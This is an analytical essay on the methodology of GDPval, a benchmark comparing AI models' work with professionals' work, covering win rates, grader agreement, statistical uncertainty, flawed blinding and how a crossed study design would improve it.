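The tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) are meant to resemble paid office work. They cover 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, journalists and industrial engineers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, but the published results come from a subset of 220, five for each.

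Professionals wrote GDPval's tasks from their own work. They needed at least four years of experience and had 14 on average, and fewer than 10% of applicants were selected. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal memo. The work took about seven hours on average. The professionals reported these times themselves and reviewers then checked them, whereas METR timed the work with a clock.

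The graders were other professionals in the same occupation, who read the request and the files and ranked two or more unlabeled products. Each model did every task three times, and three graders compared each of its products with the human one, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

Graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The win rate of OpenAI's models rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. All of these models are now several generations old.

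The 47.6% counts ties in the model's favor, so parity would be a little above 50%. If two equally good workers tied in 10% of comparisons, each would be "at least as good" in 55% of them.

Two graders who compared the same pair of products agreed 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement, so professionals often differ about which of two pieces of work is better. When new graders reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they thought its product was better in 23% of cases. A win rate counts every loss equally, but these graders most often called the losing work acceptable but weaker, and rated about 29% of it bad or worse, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use.

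### A win against one worker

Each GDPval task has a single human product, so a win shows that the model did better than the person who supplied it. If a model wins half of its comparisons, it might be better than half of the profession on every task, or it might beat everyone on half of the tasks and lose to everyone on the rest. In the second case an employer could hand half of the work to the model, but GDPval's data would look the same in both. Telling the two cases apart requires at least a second professional's attempt at the same tasks.

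Averaging over 220 tasks evens out the luck of which professional supplied which product, but the 1,980 comparisons are not independent, because the nine for each task share one human product. Treating them as independent gives Opus 4.1's score a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. If all nine comparisons for a task always came out the same way, it would be 3.4 points, and the actual standard error is somewhere between the two. A single occupation has only five tasks, so its win rate could have a standard error of up to 22 points. GDPval can therefore support a claim about its pool of experts as a whole, but hardly one about a single occupation, such as lawyers or nurses.

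GDPval also chose professionals with strong careers, so an average worker might lose to the models more often. They had an advantage too, because they wrote the tasks from their own work and knew what a good answer looked like. Each task went through about five reviews and several revisions. For a similar reason, radiology studies keep the people who set the reference standard out of the group of readers.

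METR's contractors, by contrast, knew nothing about a project except what was in the instructions. GDPval's requests give the model much of the context, and when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse.

Models can also be judged against an employer's standard instead of another person's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees. This doesn't contradict GDPval, even for the same model, because a piece of work can be better than a colleague's attempt and still not be good enough to use.

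### Can graders tell which product is the AI's?

Blinding graders who see the work itself is harder than withholding a biopsy result from a reader. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but left style and content unchanged, and they acknowledge that graders may have recognized the author. For example, OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

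Faults can also reveal that a model made a document. Over half of the PDF files that GPT-5 made contained stray black squares until the researchers wrote a prompt telling it to check its formatting. The new prompt raised its win rate by about 5 points. Some of that gain surely comes from better documents, but if graders were marking down work they believed to be an AI's, some could come from the documents no longer looking machine-made. Graders who admire AI would have the opposite bias.

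Evaluators can check the blinding by asking each grader, after the verdict, which product they think came from the AI. Asking beforehand would lead graders to look for signs of AI instead of judging quality. Including some pairs of two human products also helps, because graders then can't assume that every pair has one of each.

If a share $k$ of graders really know and the rest guess, the share of correct answers is $k + (1-k)/2$. So 70% correct answers would mean that 40% of graders know. That doesn't yet show that knowing affects their verdicts. To find out, researchers could tell a second group of graders openly which product is the AI's. In an invented example, the model wins 48% of the time with the supposedly blind graders and 42% with the informed ones. If knowing costs the model $\delta$ points, the blind graders already apply 40% of this penalty, and so

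$$(1 - 0.4)\,\delta = 6, \qquad \delta = 10$$

If the graders had been unable to tell which work was the model's, the model would have won 48 + 0.4 × 10, or 52%, of the comparisons, so imperfect blinding would have turned a narrow win into a narrow loss.

Graders who guess which product is the AI's may simply assume it is the worse one. If the AI's product is worse 60% of the time, they will be right 60% of the time without recognizing any style. The pairs in which a grader preferred the AI's product are more informative. A grader who guesses from quality alone would be wrong in all of those pairs, so if graders still identify the AI's product in more than half of them, they must be using something other than quality.

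METR avoids the problem for most of its tasks by using a program to check whether the code works, so the score doesn't depend on who wrote it. This method only works for tasks with answers a program can check.

### What a crossed design would add

In a fully crossed study, like the one of nine radiologists, researchers can tell whether errors come from a hard mammogram or a weak radiologist. The two agent evaluations let them make this kind of distinction only partly or not at all.

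| | METR's time horizon | GDPval | Fully crossed reader study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attempts per case | About four successes on average, sometimes one or none | One | One from every reader |
| Role of the people | Their times measure difficulty | Their work is the opponent | Their scores are the baseline |
| Who scores the AI | Usually a program | Three graders for each product | The reference standard |
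| Can it tell a hard case from a weak person? | Partly | No | Yes |

METR could get much of the benefit without having every contractor do every task. If it assigned tasks at random, with several contractors on each task and several tasks for each contractor, it could estimate each contractor's general speed and correct for it. Random assignment would also prevent stronger contractors from systematically getting harder tasks.

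A second human attempt at all 220 GDPval tasks would cost about $80,000. At typical wages, Patwardhan and colleagues put the average human product at $361 and a grader's review at $86. The 1,980 reviews of a single model's work would cost up to $170,000, or somewhat less if graders get faster once they know a task.

The nine comparisons per task could then be spread over more people. Three human products and three AI products make nine pairs, and one grader could judge each pair at the same total grading cost. A few pairs would still need a second grader, to measure agreement. The human products would also have to come from people who had not written the task. OpenAI could then see whether a model that wins half the time is repeatedly beating the same weak professional or beating everyone on the same easy tasks.
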